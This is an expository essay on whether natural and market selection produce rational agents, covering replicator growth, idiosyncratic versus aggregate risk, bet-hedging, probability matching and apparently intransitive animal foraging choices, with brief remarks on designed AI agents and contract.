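# Selection Pressure and the Emergence of Rationality in Agents That Replicate and Contract

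## The argument and the terms it uses

The selection argument for rationality holds that agents come to behave rationally because irrational ones leave fewer descendants or lose their resources. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal, a firm, an investor or a computer program. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some types grow faster than others.

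Versions of the argument exist in economics, biology and the theory of artificial intelligence. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman applied it to firms in the early 1950s, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, apply it to human preferences. They call the usual method in economics "creationist", because the theorist proposes axioms, judges their plausibility and works out what they imply for choice. The evolutionary method is to work out which preferences natural selection would have produced. In research on artificial agents, *Selection Theorems* uses the term "selection theorem" for any result about which kinds of agent a broad class of environments favours.

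In a separate line of thought about contract, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether the robots share a workable law with them. Agents that get what they want mainly through agreed exchange need each other's consent.

### The premises and conclusions

Put together, the two lines of thought make a composite argument with parts from different authors.

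1. Agents differ in how they choose.
2. Agents pass their way of choosing on to copies, or it persists through the capital they retain.
3. Some ways of choosing make their bearers grow faster.
4. Consistent choice with accurate beliefs is among these.
5. Where contracts are enforceable, growth also depends on the consent of others.

Conclusion A: surviving agents are approximately rational.

Conclusion B: surviving agents respect the preferences of those they deal with.

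The argument is often paired with the contrasting claim that a designed agent, whose way of choosing comes from a maker or a training process, lacks this mechanism and so need not have either trait.

Premises 1 to 3 restate the conditions for natural selection, which Bhui, Dorst and colleagues list in *The roots of rationality* as variation, heritability and selection. Any of them can fail. Selection works only on behaviour that already exists in the population so, as Blume and Easley point out, competition cannot favour profit-maximising firms if there are none. Heritability is weak where offspring resemble their parents only loosely. In a market, retained capital can serve the function of heredity, because a firm that reinvests its profits puts more money under the control of the same decision rule without anyone having to copy the rule.

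Conclusion A depends mostly on premise 4, which must be read more strongly than it is worded. If some inconsistent ways of choosing produced growth as fast as consistent choice does, inconsistent agents could survive alongside consistent ones. The conclusion follows only if departures from rational choice slow growth. Robson and Robalino give this qualified support. They argue that when gambles are statistically independent across individuals, those who maximise the appropriate form of expected utility will vastly outnumber the rest. When the gambles are correlated, however, selection may favour attitudes to risk that expected utility theory rules out.

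Conclusion B does not depend on premise 4. A thief can have orderly preferences, and a merchant who honours every contract can lack them.

### Two senses of respecting preferences

"Respect" in conclusion B has two meanings. In the first, an agent treats another's wishes as a constraint. For example, a farmer who wants her neighbour's field must offer a price the neighbour will accept, because the neighbour can refuse and a court will back the refusal. In the second, an agent treats another's wishes as a reason, giving them some weight even where nobody could refuse or punish.

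Premise 5 directly supports only respect as a constraint, and Hanson asks for no more than that. He compares the question to choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant looks for useful trading partners and protection from predation, and gives little weight to how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values.

The two senses of respect imply different behavior when enforcement weakens. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the question of what keeps a majority from seizing a minority's property today. If the answer is institutions, or features that all agents share, then law should restrain agents of any kind. If it is human traits such as empathy and conformism, then conclusion B implicitly assumes respect as a reason, because respect as a constraint depends on it.

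Understanding what others want is a separate ability. Robson and Robalino argue that the ability to ascribe preferences to others promotes evolutionary success because it helps an individual predict what others will do. A poker player, for example, uses this ability against her opponents.

### What the contrast claim does and does not assert

The contrast claim is only that a designed agent need not be rational or respectful. Its designer could still have made it so, since selection is not the only possible cause of these traits.

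It gains some force because people have known only a narrow range of agents. *In mathematical terms, what separates agents that could arise from natural selection* notes that these agents are products of life's particular history on Earth and may not represent possible agents in general. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that developers build AI systems to optimise but cannot be sure what the finished systems are optimising. They also note that AI agents lack the legal identity and registration that contracting presupposes. Premise 5 therefore barely applies to them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose to change that by giving AIs the power to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits.

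Design and selection can also operate on the same agent. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) defines a "strategic replicator" as an enduring lineage that has a utility function, controls a budget, starts and retires copies of itself, and faces some process that moves capacity towards better performers. A designer could start such a lineage, and it could still meet the first three premises.

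### Three strengths of rationality

Conclusion A means little until "rational" has a definition, and authors use at least three of different strength.

The weakest sense of rationality is consistent choice, which requires a single stable ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two axioms for it. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or ranking them equally. An investor can usually compare two portfolios this way. It is less clear that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer breaks this rule if she prefers B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its beauty. Philosophers dispute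 whether such preferences are always a mistake. One standard objection is that a trader could exploit her with a money pump, a series of swaps that she accepts one by one and that is certain to leave her worse off.

Completeness is much easier to satisfy if preferences are just patterns of choice, because an agent that must choose always chooses something. This reading suits the argument well, since selection acts on what agents do. It also means that selection does little to explain why agents' preferences are complete.

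For any finite set of options, an agent satisfies these two axioms exactly when someone can assign numbers to the options so that a higher number always marks a preferred option. These numbers show only the order of the options, so their averages can't be used to choose between gambles. For example, an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

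Expected utility maximisation is the stronger standard, for choices involving risk. It adds the independence axiom, which Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms* lists as a substitution rule. If x is at least as good as y, then a gamble between x and a third prize z is at least as good as the same gamble with y in place of x. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear should therefore prefer a coin toss for an apple or nothing to a coin toss for a pear or nothing. Demski's summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, includes a further axiom, continuity. It requires that if one option lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one.

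An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it assigned a utility u to each outcome and chose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to find such utilities with three holiday destinations. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Cardiff is given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The starting point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, but her preferences fix the relative distances between the three utilities.

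The strongest standard is expected utility maximisation with correct beliefs. A gambler who thinks that a fair coin lands heads 90 percent of the time can obey every axiom above. She accepts a bet that pays $1 on heads and costs $3 on tails because she expects to gain 60 cents per toss, but she loses $1 per toss on average. Bhui and colleagues distinguish coherence, which is whether judgements agree with one another, from correspondence, which is whether they agree with the facts. Blume and Easley call correct expectations a very strong form of rationality, and explain that economists study selection for it because consistent investors with arbitrary beliefs could produce almost any pattern of asset prices.

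All three standards concern behaviour. An agent can meet them without calculating anything, which is what economists mean by "as if" rationality. Psychologists and philosophers more often ask whether the agent reasoned well, and biologists ask whether the behaviour raised its fitness. Bhui and colleagues distinguish these three notions of rationality. They report that theorists have derived the classic axioms of choice under uncertainty from evolutionary models, and also that misperceiving the world can raise fitness. They suggest that simpler minds may choose more consistently, since many studies have found that nonhuman animals conform to the economic standard.

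### Selection, learning and design

Agents can come to behave well without any selection. Bhui and colleagues identify six adaptive processes, three within the individual and three in populations.

| Process | What changes | Example of the time involved |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | How one agent handles one decision | 3.05 seconds for the fastest Rubik's Cube solution |
| Learning | One agent, across many decisions | 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice for chess masters |
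| Development | An agent's body and mind over its life | More than 20 years for cognitive control |
| Market selection | Which market participants control resources | More than 420 years since the first modern stock exchange opened |
| Cultural evolution | The beliefs, norms and skills people take from one another | 10,000 to 20,000 years for the oldest language family |
| Genetic evolution | The inherited traits of a population | 2,000 to 20,000 years for the gene that lets adults digest milk |

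Suppose half the traders in a market follow a bad rule, and ten years later traders with good rules manage nearly all the money. If the traders with the bad rule went broke, the cause was selection. If they noticed their losses and changed their rule, the cause was learning. If they were programs and their owner rewrote them, the cause was design, which is not one of the six processes. The end state looks the same in each case, so finding rational agents in a market does not show that they are there because of selection.

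Robson and Robalino give an example in which inherited preference beats learning. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An individual who tries each option once, commits to the one that did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on A only two times in three. A type with a built-in preference for A averages 5/3 offspring, a type with a built-in preference for B averages 4/3, and the individual who tries both falls in between, at 14/9. An individual has too few births in one lifetime to learn from, whereas a built-in preference reflects the experience of many ancestors. The advantage lasts only while A remains the better option. Robson and Robalino argue that when local conditions are new, it is better to leave the choice to an individual who can observe them.

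Breeding lies between selection and design. *The Selfish Machine* compares the development of AI to domestication, in which people decide which animals reproduce and may choose them for docility. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, so one cannot simply assume that AI systems will acquire the drives of wild animals. Papers differ on what counts as selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts training by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model towards a training objective, as a selection pressure, although it does not require a population of agents that reproduce.

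### The replicator equation

The discrete replicator equation gives the speed of selection. Let x be a type's present share of the population, w its growth factor (the number of copies each member leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it survives) and W the average growth factor of the whole population. The type's new share is

x′ = x · w / W

A type's share grows whenever its growth factor exceeds the average. Bhui and colleagues explain that selection models of this kind have the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The type's old share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

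If two types start with equal shares and have growth factors of 1.05 and 1.03, the average factor is 1.04, and after one generation the faster type has 0.5 × 1.05 / 1.04, or about 50.5 percent of the population. Dividing one share by the other cancels the average, so the ratio of the faster type to the slower grows by a factor of 1.05/1.03 every generation. After 100 generations the ratio is (1.05/1.03)¹⁰⁰, or about 6.8 to 1, and the faster type makes up 87 percent of the population. The same calculation applies to two investors who start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, one earning 5 percent a year and the other 3 percent.

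The slower type has multiplied about 19 times over, even though its share of the population has shrunk. That share falls below 1 percent after about 239 generations. A faster type that starts as one individual in a thousand needs about 360 generations to reach half the population, and in a real population chance may eliminate it long before then.

The calculation treats growth factors as fixed numbers, which can hide the risk that a whole type dies at once. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) models passengers choosing between two ferries, one of them better maintained. Every rational passenger boards the better ferry, while irrational passengers end up on both. Suppose, for illustration, that the better ferry sinks on 1 percent of crossings and the worse one, independently, on 5 percent. All the rational passengers then drown on 1 percent of crossings, while all the irrational passengers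 drown only when both ferries sink, on 0.05 percent. If survivors replenish their own type after every crossing, the rational type has about a 37 percent chance of still existing after 100 crossings, and the irrational type about 95 percent.

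## What natural selection maximises when offspring numbers are uncertain

The rational ferry passengers died out sooner because they all boarded the same boat and so shared the same risk. The difference between separate and shared risks also explains why selection favours expected utility maximisation only in some cases.

Risk is idiosyncratic when it affects each individual independently, as when a predator catches one animal and misses another, and aggregate when it affects everyone at once, as a harsh winter does. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives these examples and notes that most real risks lie between the two extremes.

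### Arithmetic and geometric mean growth

In *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) derive the growth rate for each kind of risk from one simple model. Each individual leaves x offspring with probability m(x) and then dies. Offspring inherit their parent's way of choosing.

Suppose first that the risk is idiosyncratic. In a large population good and bad luck cancel out, so the average number of offspring is very close to the expected number:

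x̄ = Σ m(x) · x

The population multiplies by x̄ in every generation, so its size after t generations is N(0) · x̄ᵗ. Its long-run growth factor is therefore the arithmetic mean number of offspring.

Now suppose that the risk is aggregate, so that everyone in a generation has the same number of offspring. The population multiplies by x₁ in the first generation, x₂ in the second and so on:

N(t) = N(0) · x₁ · x₂ · … · xₜ

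Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many generations each value of x turns up in a share of them close to m(x), so the logarithm of the population grows per generation by about

Σ m(x) · ln x

The corresponding growth factor is the geometric mean, which is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever x varies. If each member of a population has 2 offspring in one generation and 4 in the next, the population grows by a factor of 8, whereas 3 offspring each in both generations would give a factor of 9.

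*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) credits this pair of results to *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969). The earlier paper found that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. For example, a population might grow by 10 percent with probability 0.9 each year and shrink by 70 percent with probability 0.1. Its expected size rises by 2 percent a year because its arithmetic mean growth factor is 1.02, but its geometric mean growth factor is about 0.97, so it almost certainly shrinks in the long run.

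### A worked example

Suppose a gamble yields 1 or 3 offspring with equal probability, and a safe option yields 1.8 on average in every generation. One type always gambles, another always plays safe, and they start with equal numbers.

If the risk is idiosyncratic, the gamblers multiply by 2 per generation and the safe type by 1.8. After 20 generations the gamblers outnumber the safe type by (2/1.8)²⁰, or about 8 to 1.

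If the risk is aggregate, the gamblers' long-run growth factor is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73. In a typical run of 20 generations, with ten good and ten bad, each original gambler has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 descendants. Each original member of the safe type has about 127,000, or about 2.2 times as many.

The second result is much less certain than the first. One extra good generation would put the gamblers ahead, and their chance of leading is about 41 percent after 20 generations, 24 percent after 100 and 1 percent after 1,000. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn, 2003) proves the general result for aggregate risk that a type that maximises the expected logarithm of its offspring will, with a probability approaching certainty, come to outnumber any other type by an ever larger factor. The expected gap between the logarithms of the two populations grows in proportion to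 time, while chance fluctuations typically grow only with the square root of time.

Sinn also explains why expected population size is a poor guide. Even under aggregate risk, each original gambler has more than a million expected descendants after 20 generations, about eight times as many as the safe type. A few very lucky runs account for most of that average, and only about 13 percent of runs reach it.

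If a type faces the same risk in every generation that all its members leave no offspring, it will almost certainly die out, however fast it grows in the meantime. Sinn concludes that selection puts a type's survival before its growth and allows no trade-off between them.

### How offspring numbers become utilities

Animals choose among foods, nests and territories, and these choices affect how many offspring they have. Robson and Samuelson write u(c) for the expected number of offspring from consuming c. An individual who faces idiosyncratic risk, with probability p of c₁ and probability 1 − p of c₂, then has

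p · u(c₁) + (1 − p) · u(c₂)

expected offspring. Selection favours the gamble with the highest value of this expression, which is the expected utility formula with expected offspring as the utility. Under aggregate risk the favoured gamble has the highest value of

p · ln u(c₁) + (1 − p) · ln u(c₂)

which is expected utility again, with the logarithm of expected offspring as the utility.

Suppose the number of offspring equals the square root of the units of food. An even gamble between 1 and 9 units of food is then an even gamble between 1 and 3 offspring. Under idiosyncratic risk, it is worth as much as 4 units for certain, since √4 = 2, the average of 1 and 3. Under aggregate risk, it is worth only 3 units, since √3 is the geometric mean of 1 and 3. Both values are below the gamble's average of 5 units, so selection favours caution in both cases. Okasha separates the two causes of this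 caution. Each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, which makes food gambles unattractive under either kind of risk. Under aggregate risk, variation in the number of offspring is a further disadvantage.

Robson and Samuelson note that evolution could give an animal such a utility function to maximise or could simply fix its choices. Robson (2001), in *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?*, argues that an advantage of having a utility function based on expected offspring is that the individual can adapt quickly to gambles with unknown odds, using a simple rule that requires no beliefs about probabilities.

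The result for idiosyncratic risk also depends on population size, since luck cancels out only in a large population. Okasha reports an approximation by the biologist John Gillespie, in which idiosyncratic risk lowers fitness by the variance of offspring number divided by the population size. Aggregate risk lowers it by half the variance, whatever the population size. The gamble on 1 or 3 offspring has a variance of 1, so in a population of 1,000 idiosyncratic risk lowers fitness by about 0.001.

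### Why one utility function cannot fit both risks

In both cases of the worked example, the individual faces the same gamble, an even chance of 1 or 3 offspring. Let v be any utility function over her own number of offspring. To make the choice that selection favours under idiosyncratic risk, she needs ½v(1) + ½v(3) to be greater than v(1.8). Under aggregate risk she needs it to be smaller, so no single v leads to the favoured choice in both cases.

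Real environments mix the two kinds of risk. Let p(s) be the probability of an environmental state s, such as a wet or a dry year, and let r(s) be a type's average number of offspring in that state. Okasha explains that selection then favours the type with the highest value of

Σ p(s) · ln r(s)

The average r(s) accounts for idiosyncratic risk, and the sum over states accounts for aggregate risk. Applying the formula requires knowing which part of a risk is shared, and one cannot infer this from the individual's own odds.

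Robson (1996) showed in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that selection in a fixed environment favours the type with the most expected offspring, and that this type's choices satisfy the expected utility theorem. In a random environment, the favoured type is less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to risk that is correlated across individuals, and its choices violate the theorem. It may even choose a gamble that is worse by the individual's own odds.

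Okasha repeats an example of this from Robson's paper. In the first gamble, a single coin toss decides whether everyone in the population leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In the second, each individual tosses her own coin and leaves 8.5 offspring or 1. Someone who cares only about her own offspring should take the first gamble, because the chances are the same and 9 is better than 8.5. However, selection favours those who take the second, because it gives a growth factor of 4.75, while the first gives √(9 × 1) = 3.

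### When choosing at random grows fastest

So far each type has always made the same choice. In Brennan and Lo's model (*The Origin of Behavior*, 2011), a type can choose at random. Each individual lives for one period, chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise, and passes f on to its offspring. All individuals who choose the same action in a generation have the same number of offspring.

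In the main example, action a yields 3 offspring in 60 percent of generations and none in the others. Action b yields 3 offspring exactly when a yields none. An individual maximises its expected number of offspring, 1.8, by always choosing a. But a type that always chooses a dies out in the first generation in which a yields none, and has only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting ten generations.

A type that chooses a with probability f multiplies by 3f in the generations that suit a and by 3(1 − f) in the others. The logarithm of its population therefore grows per generation by an average of

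0.6 · ln(3f) + 0.4 · ln(3(1 − f))

The type's long-run growth factor is highest at f = 0.6, where it is about 1.53. The type then multiplies by 1.8 in some generations and by 1.2 in others. Each member has an expected 1.56 offspring, fewer than the 1.8 expected from always choosing a.

Psychologists call this kind of choice probability matching. People guessing the tosses of a biased coin tend to guess heads about as often as it comes up, although they would win more by always guessing the likelier side. Brennan and Lo cite similar findings in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and suggest that the behaviour has a common, ancient origin. Their explanation requires aggregate risk. If each individual faced separate odds, the type that always chose a would grow by a factor of 1.8 per generation and take over. Guessing coin tosses in a laboratory carries no risk of wiping out everyone who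 guesses the same way, so the habit would have to be left over from environments where such dangers were common.

Matching the odds exactly is also a special case. Brennan and Lo prove that randomising grows fastest only when neither action has a clear advantage. Their test uses the expected values of two ratios, the number of offspring from a divided by the number from b, and the reverse. The fastest-growing type randomises if both expected values are above 1, and always chooses the action in the numerator if only one is. If the wrong action in their example left 2.5 offspring instead of none, the expected ratios would be about 1.05 for a over b and 0.98 for b over a, so the type that always chose a would grow fastest.

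When the risk is aggregate, the choice between a gamble on 1 or 3 offspring and a safe 1.8 meets the condition for randomising, because the expected ratios, 1.11 and 1.2, both exceed 1. The best probability of gambling is 3/8, which differs from the odds of the gamble itself. A type that gambles with this probability multiplies by 1.5 in bad generations and 2.25 in good ones. Its long-run growth factor is about 1.84 per generation, compared with 1.8 for a type that always plays safe and 1.73 for one that always gambles.

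Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* models an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or remain dormant in the soil. Seeds that germinate produce a yield that depends on conditions, and dormant seeds slowly lose viability. Cohen derives the fraction of seeds that should germinate for the population to grow fastest in the long run.

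An expected utility maximiser would have no reason to randomise in this way. The expected utility of a coin toss between two options is the average of their utilities, which can't exceed the larger of the two. She could be indifferent between the toss and the options, but she could not strictly prefer the toss to both.

### Relative offspring as a utility

Okasha describes a reply to Robson from the economist Philip Curry, who drew on the biologist Alan Grafen. They recover expected utility, but only if an individual's utility depends on her relative offspring, which is her own number divided by the population average.

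In the worked example, if three in eight members of the population gamble, the population averages 1.5 offspring in bad generations and 2.25 in good ones. A gambler's relative offspring are 1/1.5 = 0.67 or 3/2.25 = 1.33, and a safe player's are 1.2 or 0.8. Each offspring counts for more in a bad generation because the population average is lower. Both types average 1, so an individual who maximises expected relative offspring has no reason to switch.

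The biologist John McNamara obtained an equivalent result by changing the probabilities. He divides the probability of each state by the population's average offspring in that state. In the example, this turns even odds into weights of 60 percent for the bad state and 40 percent for the good one. With these weights, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, the same as the safe option. To an observer, the population would look too pessimistic about the odds. Okasha takes this to suggest that evolution has more in common with non-expected utility theories, in which the weight of an outcome can differ from its probability. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes a related argument that good periods can never make up for one in which the chance of survival is very low, because the chance of surviving many periods is the product of the chances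 of surviving each one.

Curry's utility function restores the axioms, but to use it, an animal would have to keep track of how many offspring everyone else has, which Okasha thinks is probably impossible for most organisms. He concludes that evolution may well produce creatures that violate expected utility theory. He considers it an open question whether evolution explains the particular violations that economists find in experiments.

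### Mixed attitudes to risk

A population can hedge without any of its members choosing at random. In Heller and Nehama's model, each agent has an ordinary, fixed attitude to risk, and these attitudes differ between agents.

In one example, a safe option yields 1 offspring and a risky one yields either 4 or 0.25. The two risky outcomes are equally likely, and everyone who takes the risk in a given generation gets the same one. The long-run growth factor per generation is 1 if everyone plays safe and √(4 × 0.25), also 1, if everyone takes the risk. If half of the population takes the risk in each generation, the population multiplies by 2.5 when the outcome is good and 0.625 when it is bad, so its long-run growth factor is √(2.5 × 0.625), or 1.25. After 20 generations, this mixed population has typically grown about 87-fold, while the other two have typically not grown.

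This works only if the inherited trait is the mixture itself. If bold parents had only bold offspring and cautious parents only cautious ones, the population would be two separate lineages, each with a long-run growth factor of 1. The gain arises because each generation's offspring divide again between bold and cautious, whatever their parents were.

Heller and Nehama also work out how widely attitudes should vary. Everyone should play safe if the arithmetic mean of the gamble is no higher than the safe option. Everyone should gamble if the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, is at least as high as the safe option. The population should split if the safe option lies between the two means. For the gamble on 1 or 3 offspring, the harmonic mean is 1.5 and the arithmetic mean is 2, so the population should split if the safe option is 1.8.

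Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for someone who values a gamble at its arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 2 for the harmonic mean. Heller and Nehama find that a population's growth is nearly optimal for any such gamble if its members' coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In the worked example, agents with a coefficient below about 0.74 would gamble. They make up about 37.2 percent of such a population, close to the optimal share of 37.5 percent.

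Each agent in this population satisfies the axioms of expected utility for the aggregate gambles it faces, but most agents do not have the logarithmic utility that would be best if all had to have the same utility function. The model allows only one risky option in each generation, and Heller and Nehama leave the case of several risky options for later research.

### Varying birth rates and sudden disasters

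The models above count offspring by generation. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths occur continuously and distinguish two kinds of aggregate risk: environmental variation, such as a run of dry years, which changes birth and death rates, and natural disasters, which remove part of the population at once. They find that selection under environmental variation favours expected utility maximisation, with the same attitude to aggregate and idiosyncratic risk. Selection under natural disasters favours less tolerance of aggregate risk, and the favoured behaviour does not fit expected utility.

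Robson and Samuelson show that the result for environmental variation is compatible with Robson's, despite the apparent contradiction. The two results use different certain outcomes as the comparison. Suppose that a population grows continuously through each generation and that the gamble multiplies it by 1 or 3 with equal probability. A factor of 1 corresponds to a growth rate of 0, and a factor of 3 to a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average rate is 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of 1.73. Aggregate risk therefore does not reduce growth relative to a certain rate of 0.55, but it does relative to a certain factor of 2, the average of 1 and 3.

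Disasters slow a population's long-run growth more than independent deaths do, even when each individual's risk is the same, because they kill a large share of the population before it can regrow. Suppose each individual has a 9 percent risk of death per year. If the deaths are independent, they lower the population's growth rate by 0.09 per year. If the deaths instead come from disasters that strike once in ten years on average and kill 90 percent of the population, each disaster lowers the natural logarithm of population size by 2.3. This lowers the average growth rate by 0.23 per year, more than twice as much.

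The effect of risk on growth also depends on age. Robson and Samuelson consider a population that cannot reproduce before a certain age and has constant fertility afterwards. Random changes in fertility that affect everyone then reduce growth, even in continuous time, because the delay between birth and reproduction acts as a generation. In their fuller model, rare changes that affect everyone raise long-run growth if they alter fertility at young ages or death rates at any age, and lower it if they alter fertility at old ages. When income determines fertility, the model predicts that people will seek aggregate income risk when young and avoid it later, and so move out of the stock market as they age.

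### Cooper's derivation of Savage's axioms

The expected utility theorem for gambles takes probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a more ambitious set of axioms for cases where the probabilities are not given. An agent who satisfies his axioms acts as if she had assigned her own probabilities to events and then maximised expected utility. In 1987 William Cooper tried to derive these axioms from evolution. Sinn reports that Cooper assumed individuals maximise their expected number of offspring.

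Cooper later presented the argument as a theorem in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (Cooper, 2009), a chapter of a book first printed in 2001. According to the theorem, organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to Savage's axioms. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it. The proof, in the book's *Appendix*, holds under the conditions that Cooper calls Model 1.

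Much depends on the assumption that selection maximises expected offspring. In the models with separate generations, this is true only if the risks are idiosyncratic and the population is large. Otherwise, one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, can fail. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect the choice between them.

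Suppose each individual tosses her own fair coin, while good and bad years are equally likely and affect everyone. On heads, the first act yields 4 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year, and the second yields an average of 2.2 in any year. On tails, both acts yield the same number. If that number is 0, the first act multiplies the type's population by 2 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, which gives no long-run growth. The second act is better because it multiplies the population by 1.1 every year. If the number is 10, the first act multiplies the population by 7 in good years and 5.5 in bad years, a long-run factor of about 6.2 per year, and the second multiplies it by 6.1. The first act is now better, although only the result shared by both acts has changed.

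Cooper recognised that the derivation had limits. Two years after his first attempt, he reported in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) that the fittest behaviour in more complicated evolutionary models often departs from standard decision theory. The fittest agent can be one that bets on one event while knowing that another is more probable, as in Brennan and Lo's example. One interpretation he offered is that the standard theory is wrong or incomplete, and that evolutionary theory should supply the criterion of rationality instead. On that view, surviving agents would count as rational whatever they did to survive, and the selection argument would no longer be evidence that they obey the axioms.

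## Evolved behaviour that breaks the rules of rational choice

The violations of expected utility theory described so far arise from risks that many individuals share. An animal can also appear to break simpler rules, such as transitivity, while making the choices that maximise its own fitness. These cases test premise 4 of the selection argument, that consistent agents grow faster.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks whether adaptive and rational behaviour can differ. He examines six kinds of behaviour, which Robert Wilson lists in a review as cooperation, fairness, trust, intransitive choice, risky choice and choice over time. In another review, the philosopher Jonathan Birch reports Okasha's verdict that most of the alleged irrationality disappears on closer analysis. The theorist can choose a different utility function, describe the options more carefully, or refine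 the rule that the animal supposedly broke.

Many of the social cases are consistent with rational choice under a different utility function. Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers seal the nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold. This looks irrational if a worker's utility depends only on her own survival, but not if it also counts benefits to her relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, a trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by c and increases a relative's by b will spread if r · b > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings in most animals r is 1/2, so a trait that loses its bearer one offspring will spread if the sibling gains more than two. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, notes that this simple form of the rule holds only if these losses and gains are additive.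 Fairness can be treated similarly, by including a dislike of unequal shares in the utility function.

Okasha makes an exception for the violations that arise from aggregate risk, which he accepts as genuine.

An animal's choices are intransitive if it takes B over A, C over B and A over C. No assignment of numbers to the three options fits these choices, whatever else the animal cares about, so anyone who wants to call it rational has to argue that the options differed from one choice to the next.

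### Choices that depend on what else is on offer

In 2014 John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published a model in which an animal gathers food fastest by choosing in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model's premises are that the options available now indicate which are likely to be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

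Huneman and Martens (2017) work through a simplified version with three foods in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*. If we take their unit of time to be a minute, A yields 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat, B yields 8 and takes 5 minutes, and C yields 18 and takes 10 minutes. A and C disappear after one minute, whether or not the animal has chosen them. B stays available if it was there at the start, and a food that was missing at the start never appears. The animal wants as much energy as possible over 20 minutes.

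| Foods on offer | Energy over 20 minutes | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 20. B four times: 32 | B |
| B and C | B four times: 32. C, then B twice: 34 | C |
| A and C | A: 20. C, then nothing: 18 | A |
| A, B and C | A: 20. B four times: 32. C, then B twice: 34 | C |

The choices in the first three rows form a cycle. Those in the last two rows break another rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should not reverse the choice between two others. Adding B switches the animal's first choice from A to C.

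The cycle arises because the value of the animal's time depends on which foods are available. When B is available, each minute spent on another food loses the animal the 1.6 units of energy that B would have provided. After subtracting this lost energy, C is worth 18 − 16 = 2, B is worth 0 and A is worth 20 − 32 = −12. When B is missing, the animal has no other use for the time, so A is worth its full 20 units and C its full 18.

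Both premises are necessary. If all three foods took equally long to eat, the animal would finish at the same time whatever it chose, so it should always take the food with the most energy. If the available options carried no information about the future, a minute would be worth the same in every choice, and ranking the foods by energy minus the value of the time spent eating would be consistent.

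Trimmer explained in BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* that people who saw such behaviour used to assume that the animal was poorly adapted to the task or that the best solution was too demanding to compute. The model adds the possibility that the cycle is itself the best solution. It does not show whether any cycle observed in a real animal has this cause.

### Choices that depend on the animal's state

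*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value also depends on the condition of the animal choosing it. Suppose a bird can have 5 units of food for certain or an even chance of 0 or 10. If it needs 4 units to survive the night, it should take the certain 5. If it needs 6, it should gamble, because it would starve on 5. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* simulated people who had to earn a minimum number of points to stay in a game. As the minimum rose and the environment became poorer, players had to be more willing to gamble to have the best chance of survival, although risk neutrality always produced the highest average score.

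An experimenter who tests some pairs of foods on hungry animals and other pairs on full ones may therefore record a cycle even though the animals choose consistently in each state. This can't explain every cycle, because *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found several within a single condition, when a monkey called Ada had already eaten her fill. Overall, the study found that hunger makes choices more consistent. One possible reason is that mistakes about food do little harm to a full animal.

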